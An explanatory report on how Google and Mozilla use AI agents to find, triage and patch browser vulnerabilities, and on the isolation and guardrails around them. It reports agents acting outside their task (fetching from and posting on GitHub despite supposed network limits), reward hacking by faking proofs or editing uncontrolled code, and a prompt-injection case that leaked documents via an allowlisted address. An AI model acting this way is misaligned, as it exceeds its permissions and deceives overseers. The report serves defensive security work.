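# Using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities safely: isolation, guardrails and models acting outside their task

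## How AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities, and what can go wrong

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not, such as hand over private files. An exploit is a method or program that uses the flaw to cause harm. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Software makers have long searched for flaws by reading code, paying outside researchers and fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. They now also use AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a tool, such as a compiler or a command line, and uses the result to choose its next step.

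The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits and collects its output. The pipeline is the whole sequence from searching for a flaw to shipping the fix. Finding flaws has become the easy part, and the bottleneck is now confirming that a flaw is real, deciding how urgent it is and fixing it, according to *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a May 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

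Google, Mozilla and Microsoft all run such pipelines, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest for fully automatic ones. Anthropic restricts access to one strong bug-finding model through a programme named Project Glasswing. Outsiders have misled agents in build systems, and in July 2026 agents under test caused a real breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

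### Two things called a sandbox

Engineers use the word "sandbox" for two different barriers. The first is the browser sandbox, which protects a user's computer from web pages. Chrome splits itself into several processes, which are separately running programs with their own memory. Web pages run in a "renderer" process with few rights, while a "browser" process with wide rights coordinates the rest. An attacker therefore usually needs one vulnerability to run code in the renderer and another to break out of it, as Google's *Use-after-freedom* (2022) explains. Firefox also runs untrusted web content in a low-rights process, according to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*.

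The other barrier is the restricted machine or network in which the AI agent runs, more clearly called the isolated environment. It protects the company's systems, and everyone else's, from the agent and any programs it starts. An agent can face both barriers at once, such as when it looks for a way out of the browser sandbox while working inside an isolated environment.

### One bug, from suspicion to update

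Take an invented browser, written in C++, that shows captions under videos. A timer stores the memory address of the video player and asks it for the next caption at every tick:

```cpp
class CaptionTimer {
  Player* player_;   // address of the player in memory
  void Tick() { player_->ShowNextCaption(); }
};
```

The programmer who wrote this code assumed that the player would exist for as long as the timer. Years later, a colleague let scripts on a web page delete a video while it plays. When a script does this, the browser frees the player's memory for other uses, but the timer still holds the old address and uses it at the next tick, an error called a use-after-free. By then the memory may hold something else, and a hostile page can try to fill it with data the attacker chose. If this works, the browser treats that data as a player and may run the attacker's code.

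Google notes that bugs of this kind typically begin as a reasonable assumption that a later change breaks. They are also common. *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, covers 912 serious bugs from 2015 onwards. About 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-frees.

Before the search starts, somebody has to write a threat model, which describes what counts as a vulnerability. For instance, developers might treat web pages as hostile but trust the user's own settings file. One team that Anthropic worked with had a false-positive rate of 40%, even though its agent's demonstrated attacks worked, because the developers dismissed attacks that did not fit the project's threat model. An agent needs the source code, its history and the design documents to help write a threat model.

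The agent then searches the code and finds that `Tick()` uses the stored address and that nothing clears the address when the player goes away. It has not yet confirmed that this is a bug. This step requires read access to the source files and a connection to the model, which often runs on another company's servers.

Next, the agent writes a test case, which is a small web page that starts a captioned video, deletes it with a script and waits for the next tick. If the page triggers the flaw, it is a proof of concept, an input that shows that the vulnerability is real. For this step, the agent needs somewhere to write files, a command line and a copy of the browser it is allowed to run.

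An ordinary copy of the browser might not crash on this page, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while. The agent therefore uses a copy compiled with AddressSanitizer, a memory-error detector. The compiler adds checks to the program, and a library tracks which memory is in use as the program runs. The program stops at the first error and prints a report. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual from the compiler project that maintains the tool, demonstrates this with a short program that allocates an array, frees it and then reads from it. The report shows where the program allocated, freed and read the memory. The checks typically halve a program's speed. False alarms are rare, which matters because most browser crashes are not security problems. For example, Chromium crashes on purpose when memory runs out.

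A second agent, called a critic, can then judge the first agent's finding. Anthropic advises starting the critic in a fresh container (a lightweight isolated environment) with only the code and the finding, since a critic that sees the first agent's reasoning may simply agree with it. The critic should be told to disprove the finding. Among the teams Anthropic worked with, such a critic roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings, and requiring it to build its own proof of concept brought false positives to near zero.

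The next step is triage, which means checking the report, rating the bug's severity and sending it to the person who must fix it. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* make the rating depend on where the error occurs. A bug in the caption code is high severity if the code runs in the sandboxed renderer. It is critical if the code runs in the browser process and a web page can reach it, but high if the attacker must first take over the renderer. Chromium aims to get fixes to all users in under 30 days for critical bugs and under 60 for high-severity bugs. An agent that does triage needs access to the bug database, which is sensitive because it also holds all the other unfixed flaws.

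A fixing agent drafts a repair, the obvious one being to cancel the timer whenever the browser destroys a player. The agent first writes a test that fails on the old code, then makes the change and checks that the test passes. A critic agent can review the draft before a human developer does. The agents need the compiler, the test suite and a private copy of the source code that they can edit. They do not need permission to change the official code, since the developer who approves the fix can do that.

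The agent needs no access at the release stage, but this is when the patch gap opens. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and reaching users. Anyone can read an open-source browser's code, so attackers can work back from the fix to the flaw. Ressler (2023), in *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, tells Chrome's developers to ship security fixes quickly rather than disguise them, because attackers will see through the disguise. Even a shipped update does nothing until the user restarts the browser, and that wait can add significantly to the risk, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

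AI has made the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, more dangerous. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 public security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs scripts on web pages. The median fix had been public for 19 days before users could get it. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. These exploits targeted the engine alone, so an attacker would still need a second flaw to escape the browser sandbox. Still, attackers can start building an exploit as soon as a pipeline publishes a fix, so a software maker that finds bugs faster without shipping fixes faster gives them more to work with.

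### Reading the code and running the program

An agent that only reads source code can say that the caption timer looks dangerous, but it cannot test whether a web page can reach the faulty line or whether a check elsewhere prevents the harm. Mozilla's early experiments with models that only read code produced too many false reports to be practical on a large scale, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Results improved with better models and a harness that let the agent create and run test cases, and so discard guesses it could not reproduce.

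Anthropic reports that several teams, including its own, have found recent models effective at finding vulnerabilities by reading code without running it, although people then have to spend more time verifying the findings. When an agent does run the code, a working proof of concept confirms the vulnerability, but a failed attempt does not show that the code is safe.

An agent that runs the program it is testing needs stronger confinement than one that only reads the code. Reading requires only tools that search and open files, whereas an agent that compiles and runs software can in principle run anything. It is also deliberately trying to break the program, with inputs that could let attack code take control. Anthropic considers a container enough for an agent that only reads, but says the target program and the proofs of concept should run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with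 its own operating system. Containers on one machine normally share the core of a single operating system, so a flaw in that core could let attack code escape.

Building software also requires downloading other software, which a closed network blocks. Anthropic's solution is to open the network only during set-up. Engineers download the components, build the program, save a snapshot of the machine and then cut every connection except the one to the model. Each run starts from the snapshot. Setting the component versions in advance also improves the results. One team's agent reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the one actually in use.

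### Five ways a pipeline can fail

The agent may take an out-of-task action, which is one that its assignment neither asked for nor permitted. Anthropic gives two small examples. One team told a model that it had no network access when it did, and the model discovered that it could fetch files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Another team's agent answered a question on GitHub during a scan. The guardrail is a limit that holds whatever the agent decides, such as an isolated environment that blocks all programs or network destinations except those on an allowlist. Asking a person to approve each step is weaker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

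An agent can also reward hack inside its environment, which means it gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It might "prove" the caption bug with a test that corrupts memory directly instead of triggering the bug. An independent check helps catch this. For example, Xiao and colleagues counted a Firefox crash only if it happened in the vulnerable version and not in the repaired one.

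Reports of unfixed vulnerabilities may leak, and a report that includes a proof of concept gives an attacker much of what an exploit needs. The backlog can be large. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 97. Teams can guard against leaks by tightly limiting which people and agents can read the reports, and by using coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. The delay is customarily limited to 90 days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports private for several months after the fix ships, to protect people who are slow to update.

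Source code or credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) may leak. The best guardrail is to keep credentials out of the isolated environment, so that they can't be stolen from it. The next best is to block outgoing traffic, but an allowlist of approved addresses can still let data out. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file made an agent send a user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic's own address, which was on the allowlist. The network filter had checked only the destination. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the credentials issued to the machine that sent it.

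A pipeline's agents read a lot of outside text, from bug reports to other people's code. Attackers can plant instructions in that text to try to make an agent follow them, which is called prompt injection. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrated an attack that ran unauthorised code when a user asked an agent to assess a third-party library. Training and filters make such attacks less likely to work. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Because attackers can usually try again, the sturdier guardrail is limiting what an agent that reads outside text can do, by giving it no credentials, no way to publish and no right to change the official code.

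Finally, the fix may be wrong. Suppose the drafted repair cancels the caption timer when a script deletes the video, but not when the user closes the part of the page that contains it. The proof of concept stops working, but the flaw is still there. Researchers on automatic repair distinguish plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones, and *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies this distinction to security. A patch can also block too much, for example by preventing pages from deleting captioned videos at all. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) counts a patch that stops the proof of concept but breaks part of a feature as worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. In *Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026), only 24.8% of AI-written security patches were fully correct, though newer models may well do better. The most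 worrying were the 10.3% that kept the program working but left it insecure, since a developer who tries out such a patch will notice nothing wrong.

Anthropic recommends a series of checks, starting with the easiest to run. The patched program must compile and pass its new tests, the original proof of concept must fail, and the old test suite must still pass, which would catch the ban on deleting videos. Then a fresh agent attacks the patch, with a fair chance of finding the case where the user closes part of the page. Anthropic still wants a human to take responsibility for the patch, partly because the developers have information the model may lack, such as upcoming changes to the same code.

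## Google Chrome: scanning source code on locked-down machines

The agents that search Chrome's source code for flaws read it but never run it. *Stronger with every update*, which the Chrome Security Team published on 30 July 2026, describes this setup and explains how AI now also helps to triage reports and draft fixes. Those later stages run code, and Google has published far less about how it confines them.

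### From fuzzing to a Gemini harness

Chrome's engineers began in 2023 by using language models to improve fuzzing. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it altered inputs. It needs extra code to pass those inputs to the program, and it can't test parts that this code doesn't reach. Google (2024) had models write some of this code for OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz then found two new vulnerabilities in cJSON and libplist, widely used projects that it had already fuzzed for years.

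In 2024 the Chrome team worked with Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research group, on Naptime, which gave models specialised tools for this research. In 2025 the two teams and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind followed it with Big Sleep, an agent that searches for vulnerabilities. It found some in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine.

The current harness dates from early 2026 and first used Google's Gemini model. It searched much more of Chrome's code than the earlier tools had, with fewer false positives. Many people on the team were convinced when it found a flaw that, for more than 13 years, had let an attacker who had taken over a renderer trick the browser process into reading files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545, its number in the public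 catalogue of vulnerabilities, and attributes it to poor data checking in the navigation code. A flaw like this doesn't have to corrupt memory, so a fuzzer that relies on crashes can easily miss it.

Google has since extended the harness to support several models, because different models have different strengths. These include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The harness also has a knowledge base that contains every catalogued Chrome vulnerability and the project's Git history, which records every change to the code. The history includes changes too recent to be in a model's training data, and it can reveal bugs that a later change created, like the one in the caption timer.

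Developers can also add a SECURITY.md file to a code directory to explain which inputs come from an attacker and which the code can trust. The file beside the caption timer might state that a web page can delete a video at any moment. A critic agent with its own context also reads these files, and can reject a finding that assumes an attacker has powers the threat model rules out. Google repeats the whole search because a model may find a bug it missed on an earlier run, and newer models may find bugs that older ones could not.

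Chromium has a related public file, *Security for Agents*, that advises AI agents on auditing the browser. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) invites outside researchers to give it to their own agents. Every report must fit a one-sentence pattern in which an attacker takes certain steps to make Chromium do something that harms the user. The file also defines the evidence for each type of bug. For instance, an agent can show that an attacker could run code in the browser process by making that process crash with an AddressSanitizer report of a use-after-free. The file lists common reports that are not security bugs, such as crashes that a safety check causes on purpose and pages that only freeze the browser.

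Some of these rules make reward hacking harder. Chromium ignores anything a proof of concept writes to a log, because an agent could print "exploit successful" without exploiting anything. An agent may imitate an attacker-controlled renderer by changing Chromium's source, but only the code that runs in the renderer. Otherwise it could plant a bug in the browser process and then report it.

### Guardrails on the scan

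Google lists several restrictions on its scanning agents. The first is that the AI analyses code "strictly at rest", so an agent can open files and reason about them but doesn't start the browser. Because no attack code runs, none can break out, but the scan also doesn't produce working proof that the flaws it suspects are real. Mozilla, by contrast, lets its agents run Firefox.

The scanning machines have no general internet access, so an agent there can't fetch files from GitHub or post to it, which agents did in Anthropic's two examples of out-of-task actions. It also can't easily send details of an unfixed vulnerability to an outsider. The machines probably still have some connections, at least to any model that runs elsewhere.

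Google therefore intercepts every network request and checks both the destination and the program making the request against allowlists. For example, if the harness is allowed to contact a model service and an agent gets some other program to contact the same address, Google's filter could block the request, whereas a filter that checked only the destination would let it through. Neither check would stop an approved program from sending data to the wrong account at an approved address, as happened to Anthropic. Google has not said whether it also checks the credentials on each request.

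The company also says it never runs models in an unrestricted mode. It doesn't define the term, but presumably means the setting in many coding agents that lets them run any command without asking. A model that misunderstands its task can do much more damage with this setting on.

Finally, Google strictly limits the ability of sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, to change the local system or open files outside designated source directories. This protects any credentials stored elsewhere on the machine and makes it harder for a sub-agent to tamper with the harness or the network filter. The limits also reduce the harm from prompt injection, which could come from any of the more than 2,300 outside software components Chrome depends on. A misled sub-agent might still overlook a flaw or invent one, but it would have few ways to affect anything beyond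 its own report.

These sensible choices cover out-of-task actions and leaks better together than any one would alone. However, their strength depends on what enforces them, which Google has not explained. An operating system or virtual machine can enforce a limit whatever the agent decides, but if the harness merely refuses certain requests, a mistake in its code may let the agent get around the limit. Google also hasn't published how often the network filter blocked a request, which would help show how often its models try to act outside their task.

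### Triage has to run the code

By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. In Google's main bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, duplicate reports are 15 times as common as in 2023 and the average report is three times as long, according to the company's *Expanding Transparency*. Triaging one Chrome report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes more. Google has increasingly handed this work to a system that combines fixed rules with AI.

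The system first removes spam and duplicate reports and checks that each remaining report clearly describes a security flaw in Chrome. Then it looks for a proof of concept and tries it on the operating systems and browser versions that the report names. If the proof works, the system attaches details such as the stack trace, a list of the functions running at the moment of the crash. Next, it adds a severity rating, which developers can change, and works out when the bug entered the code. Finally, it sends the report to the right component and a human owner. Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours a month, but says the figure is hard to measure precisely.

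The second phase can't happen "at rest", because the proof has to be run. Chromium accepts proofs from outsiders in the form of a web page, a script for V8, a Python program that starts a small web server, or a patch to Chromium's own source code. Reproducing some reports therefore means running an outsider's Python code or compiling their changes to the browser.

Older documents only partly show where this happened before the AI system arrived. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* explains that either ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, or the staff member on triage duty reproduces a bug. The project asks researchers not to send proofs that need Python with full administrator rights. Chromium's staff guide, *Security Shepherd*, also mentions bugs that ClusterFuzz has partly triaged.

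Google has not said how it confines the new triage stage, including whether the proofs still run on ClusterFuzz, whether an agent or a fixed script starts the browser, and whether the machine can reach the internet. The guardrails it published in July are for its "internal scans". *Strengthening Chrome Enterprise Security* (Rafa, 2026), which described the process to business administrators on 26 August, repeated the restrictions on scanning and added none for triage.

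This omission matters more than it would for the scan. A triage agent reads text from strangers, who could hide instructions in it to rate a serious bug as harmless or to leak other reports, which the agent needs to spot duplicates. In one safe design, a fixed script would run each proof on a disposable machine and return only the crash report, and the agent that reads the text could not run programs or publish anything. Google may already do this, but outsiders can't tell.

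### Drafting and checking the fix

Once a bug has an owner, a fixing agent receives the details and proposes several repairs. A critic agent chooses the best one and prepares material to help a developer judge it. The two agents work in a loop modelled on code review, with the critic checking that the code works and follows the project's style. Other agents write tests and make sure the tests work on all the systems Chrome supports, which Google says can save up to weeks of a developer's time. A human developer reviews the result.

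Proposing several repairs should help prevent incomplete fixes. For the caption bug, a good critic would choose the repair that covers every way the player can disappear. Google says the scan's critic has a separate context, but it doesn't say whether the critic in the fixing loop does too, or whether that critic tries to attack the repaired browser, as Anthropic recommends.

This stage also runs code, because checking that a test works means compiling and running it. Google has not described the isolated environment for the fixing and test-writing agents, or said whether they can reach the internet or submit changes themselves. Apart from the agents' own checks, the only safeguard it names at this stage is the developer's review, which can catch a bad patch but comes too late to stop an agent from misusing the machine while writing it.

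Agents also look for bugs in new code before it ships. Chrome's continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests changes, runs Big Sleep and CodeMender over all changes every 24 hours. CodeMender is a Google DeepMind agent that writes patches and tests them by running the program. In May 2026 these daily runs kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one that Google calls critical. Other models check each change as a developer submits it, looking in particular for edits that seem harmless but make old code elsewhere dangerous.

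### What the numbers count

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek counted over 1,800 fixes in 2026 by late July and reported that the surge began in April. A jump this large, soon after the harness appeared, is strong evidence that AI made a large difference, but it doesn't mean that AI found and fixed all 1,072 bugs.

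Chrome 149 contained 429 security fixes when it first came out in June, and Google had discovered 371 of those flaws itself, according to Particle News' *Chrome 149 patches 429 vulnerabilities in single update*. External researchers found the other 58, and some of them probably used AI too. Google's 371 may also include bugs that fuzzers or employees found without a language model. Google says fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code. SecurityWeek reported just over 100 critical and high-severity flaws in Chrome 149, about a quarter of the total.

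People and models also share the work of fixing vulnerabilities. Models draft candidate fixes for "most vulnerabilities" and people fix the rest alone, but Google hasn't published how many drafts developers accept unchanged. The more than 20 vulnerabilities blocked in May are easier to credit to the agents, though ordinary tests or reviewers might have caught some of them before release. The clearest case for AI is the 13-year-old file-reading flaw, which other methods had missed before the harness found it.

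More seriously, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) points out that Google did not report how many fixes it later withdrew, how many broke something else or how many drafts the critic rejected. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 1,072 repairs were both complete and harmless. The best evidence that the fixing agents are safe to use at this scale would be a low rate of reversals over several releases, which Google is well placed to publish.

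### Getting fixes to users faster

Chrome's patch gap is long by default, because a change to the main code normally takes weeks to reach the stable channel, the version that nearly everyone uses. To shorten the gap, Google copies security fixes into the current stable version, depending on their severity, and watches that version for new crashes. In July it was moving from weekly security updates to a trial of two a week, and to a new milestone every two weeks. Google released Chrome 150 to the stable channel on 30 June, and the faster pace meant that users were receiving fixes for Chrome 157 by 10 November.

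Google is also automating the release notes and public descriptions of vulnerabilities, which would otherwise delay frequent updates. It may restrict access to bug details until most users have the fix, and Chromium opens most reports to the public 14 weeks after the fix enters the main code. Attackers can still work from the fix itself despite these restrictions.

According to Google, triage, fixing, testing and release now take one or two days, but users must then restart the browser to get the fix. To shorten that delay, Google is developing "dynamic patching", which would replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser stays open. For example, a renderer could restart with the new code without closing the user's windows. Since Chrome 150, the Mac version has also restarted itself when an update is ready and no windows are open.

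Even with faster agents, some bugs still take much longer than two days. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for Chrome 151, released in July, lists a critical flaw that the company's own staff or tools reported on 18 May. Google's (2026) note on Chrome 152, released in August, lists a critical use-after-free that an outsider reported more than four months earlier, on 27 March. Another August update fixed a critical flaw reported on 5 April (Google, 2026). All three took longer than Chromium's 30-day target for critical bugs. The notes give only the date of each report and the version with the fix, so they don't show whether the time went on triage, repair or release.

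A fix that ships within days has had less testing. The risk is greater if AI drafted the fix, which is another reason the missing figures on reversals matter. Google faces a similar trade-off as it starts to update all outside components automatically to their newest versions. This brings in security fixes sooner but could also bring in a malicious release. Google says it will check safety signals about each project before updating.

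Google is also trying to make classes of bugs harmless, so that less depends on winning this race. MiraclePtr, its safer replacement for ordinary C++ pointers, prevents attackers from exploiting many use-after-frees, and Chromium no longer counts a use-after-free as a security bug if MiraclePtr fully protects against it. The team is turning to Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, for new components and for parts with a long record of bugs.

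### Outside researchers as a check on the scan

The flood of reports also changed what Google pays outsiders for. On 30 April 2026 it cut the base reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, with more for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit, SecurityWeek reported. It asked for short reports containing little more than a working proof, since its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes. It also ended bonuses for showing that a bug lets an attacker run code in the renderer. In a statement quoted by OKDiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error*, Google said AI had made such demonstrations almost routine. Google wanted to prioritize the kinds of flaws that are still hard for AI tools to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* (2026).

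On 13 October Google partly reversed course. It raised the base reward to $2,000 and offered up to $20,000 for the most serious memory errors and for escapes from the browser sandbox that involve no memory error. It also brought back a $2,000 bonus for new fuzzers and began paying $2,000 for some medium-severity bugs if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) quotes Google as saying that a main goal of the programme is to improve the company's internal testing by learning which vulnerabilities are the most severe and hardest to uncover. Outside reports can also reveal bugs that the agents missed in code they had already scanned.

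Google's separate bounty program for its open-source software stopped taking reports about products on 1 October because most of the automated submissions were invalid, according to Channel 24's Russian-language report *Пользователи сами виноваты*.

The hardest outside test of Chrome is a full-chain exploit, which combines several flaws to get from a web page to control outside the browser sandbox. In April Google capped its bonuses for these exploits at four, each worth $250,000 if the attack worked from an ordinary web page, and researchers had claimed all four by October. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that one payment of $250,000 went to the security company XBOW, whose researchers used an OpenAI model to build such an exploit in six days. Criminals and spies have also kept finding flaws, and on 9 November Google fixed the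 eighth Chrome zero-day of the year that attackers were already using, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome*.

Google's agents have found many bugs, but capable outsiders can still find more. These attacks targeted the browser, so they didn't test how well Google confines its own agents. As of early December 2026, no one, including Google, had published a test of the scan's network filter, file restrictions or other guardrails.

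## Mozilla Firefox: letting the model run the browser in disposable virtual machines

Mozilla's AI agents read Firefox's code and also run the browser, so they can prove that a flaw is real. Google's scan of Chrome can't do this. Mozilla adopted this method in early 2026, after a trial by Anthropic.

### Anthropic's 112 reports

By late 2025 Anthropic needed a harder test for its models, because Claude Opus 4.5 had almost solved CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested. They first gave Claude Opus 4.6 old versions of the browser, and it reproduced a high percentage of the vulnerabilities that people had found in them. But the model might have seen some of these in its training data,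 so the researchers then asked it to find unreported bugs in the current version.

Anthropic's researchers began with the JavaScript engine, which they could analyse separately from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes Claude reported a use-after-free bug. Three researchers confirmed it and sent Mozilla a report with a fix that Claude had drafted. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes nobody had checked by hand.

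Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports, 22 of which described vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. The other 90 bugs were not security-sensitive, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. Some were failed assertions, where a program's internal check fails. Fuzzers also find many of these, but the model found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

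Four out of five reports were therefore unrelated to security, but Mozilla welcomed them because they included small test cases that let engineers reproduce each problem quickly. Engineers began fixing the bugs within hours. The volume was still a strain, and in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead compared the work to an incident response, the emergency effort that normally follows an attack. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

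### One file per machine

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, a natural starting point because a fuzzing system already runs test copies of the browser on many machines and records the crashes. The agent replaces the random inputs with ones it has reasoned about.

Each job gets one target file and a short-lived virtual machine. Mozilla picks the targets using human judgement and automated signals. It has kept the core instruction simple, telling the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asking it to find the bug and build a test case. The job writes its findings to a storage bucket, a shared online file store.

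The rest of the pipeline compares the findings with known bugs to remove duplicates, triages what is left and tracks each bug until a fix ships. Mozilla says other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but the later steps have to fit each project's code and procedures. Mozilla adjusted its own steps many times with the engineers receiving the bugs.

The first experiments used Opus 4.6 to look for escapes from the browser sandbox. When Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, it could easily swap the new model into the same pipeline. The new model was better at finding, proving and explaining bugs.

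### A crash as the test of a finding

A model can easily describe a plausible bug, but a developer may need hours to show that the bug doesn't exist. Many open-source maintainers came to dread AI-written reports for this reason. In Mozilla's harness, the agent tests each suspected bug and drops any it can't reproduce in Firefox.

Memory errors suit this method especially well because AddressSanitizer, the memory-error detector, either reports an error or doesn't. If it doesn't, the harness tells the agent to keep working. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Grinstead said there had been fewer than 15 false positives in total. The pipeline had found at least 271 real bugs by then, so false positives were at most about 5% of its output. Most occurred because the agent had changed some condition to make the bug appear, such as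 turning on a setting meant only for testing. Mozilla updates the harness whenever this happens.

Some bugs can't be judged by whether they cause a crash. The pipeline found one that let an attacker who controlled a web page's process send any image to the privileged part of Firefox as a wallpaper. This would be dangerous only if the image-decoding code also had a flaw. AddressSanitizer has nothing to detect until somebody finds that second flaw, so a person has to decide whether the first one matters.

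### Altering only the code an attacker would control

Telling the agent to keep working until the browser crashes also encourages reward hacking, since the easiest way to crash a browser is to break it first. The risk is greatest when the agent is looking for sandbox escapes, because it then has a legitimate reason to edit Firefox's source code.

Firefox's "content" and "parent" processes correspond to Chrome's renderer and browser processes. A proof of a sandbox escape assumes that an attacker has already used another bug to take over a content process and can run any code in it. To imitate this attacker, the agent may edit Firefox, as long as the altered code runs only in the content process. Mozilla applies similar rules to outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and Chromium's instructions for AI agents contain the same limit.

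Bug 2021894, which the pipeline found, shows why the limit matters. It involves IndexedDB, a database that browsers provide for web pages. The parent process counts how many parts of the program are using certain objects, and frees an object's memory when its count reaches zero. The bug was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two operations happen with particular timing. A compromised content process could exploit it to corrupt the count, causing the parent to free an object and then use it again.

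An ordinary content process would presumably never send messages in the pattern that causes this, so the agent has to alter the content process. That is fair, because an attacker who controlled the process could do the same. But if the agent could also edit the parent process, it could add a line that lowers the count by one. AddressSanitizer would then report a use-after-free much like the real one, even though the flaw existed only in the agent's copy of Firefox. If the agent leaves the parent process unchanged, the error must come from code that users have.

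Some of the other proofs imitate a person or a server. In one, the agent patched Firefox's colour picker to simulate a user choosing a colour, which a test can't easily do otherwise. In another, it intercepted the functions that look up website addresses to act as a malicious server. These changes are acceptable, like the altered content process, because they simulate something that could happen on a user's computer. Changing a testing setting that no user switches on doesn't meet that standard.

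Mozilla has not explained whether software enforces the rule or a person checks the altered code afterwards. A list of the edited files would not always show whether an edit broke the rule, because content and parent processes share much of Firefox's code.

### What the 423 fixes consist of

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. The figure rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026 and to 423 in April.

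The April total of 423 includes 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, as Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered*. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, in three roughly equal groups: bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, those the pipeline found with other models, and those found by fuzzing and other methods. The pipeline therefore found about 345 of the 423, or four in five. Google has not published a comparable breakdown for Chrome.

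At the time, Mozilla grouped the bugs it found internally under shared CVE entries, the numbered records in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Three of these entries for Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. This is more than 271 because it also includes bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each bug, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that CVE counts are a poor measure of security, partly because companies don't have to assign a CVE to a bug they find themselves. The change also makes recent releases look worse than old ones. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Firefox 159 had 167 security patches. Firefox 160 fixed almost 100 CVEs, according to Hackaday's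 *This Week In Security* (2026). Comparing fixes over the same months avoids this problem. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes between February and late October as in the same period of 2025.

In April Mozilla wrote that it had found no category of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. This claim was about kinds of bugs, and many individual bugs remained. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities. Newer code may have introduced some of these, but the earlier scans probably missed others.

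### High severity without an exploit

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high-severity bug is one that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complex steps. A low one is a nuisance, such as a harmless crash. None of the 271 was critical, because Mozilla reserves that rating for bugs that are already public or that attackers are already using. Chromium bases its critical rating on which process the bug affects, so the two browsers' ratings are not comparable.

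Mozilla generally rates a bug by its symptoms, without first building an exploit. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds memory access, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. This avoids dismissing a dangerous bug because one engineer failed to exploit it, and it leaves more time to find and fix other bugs.

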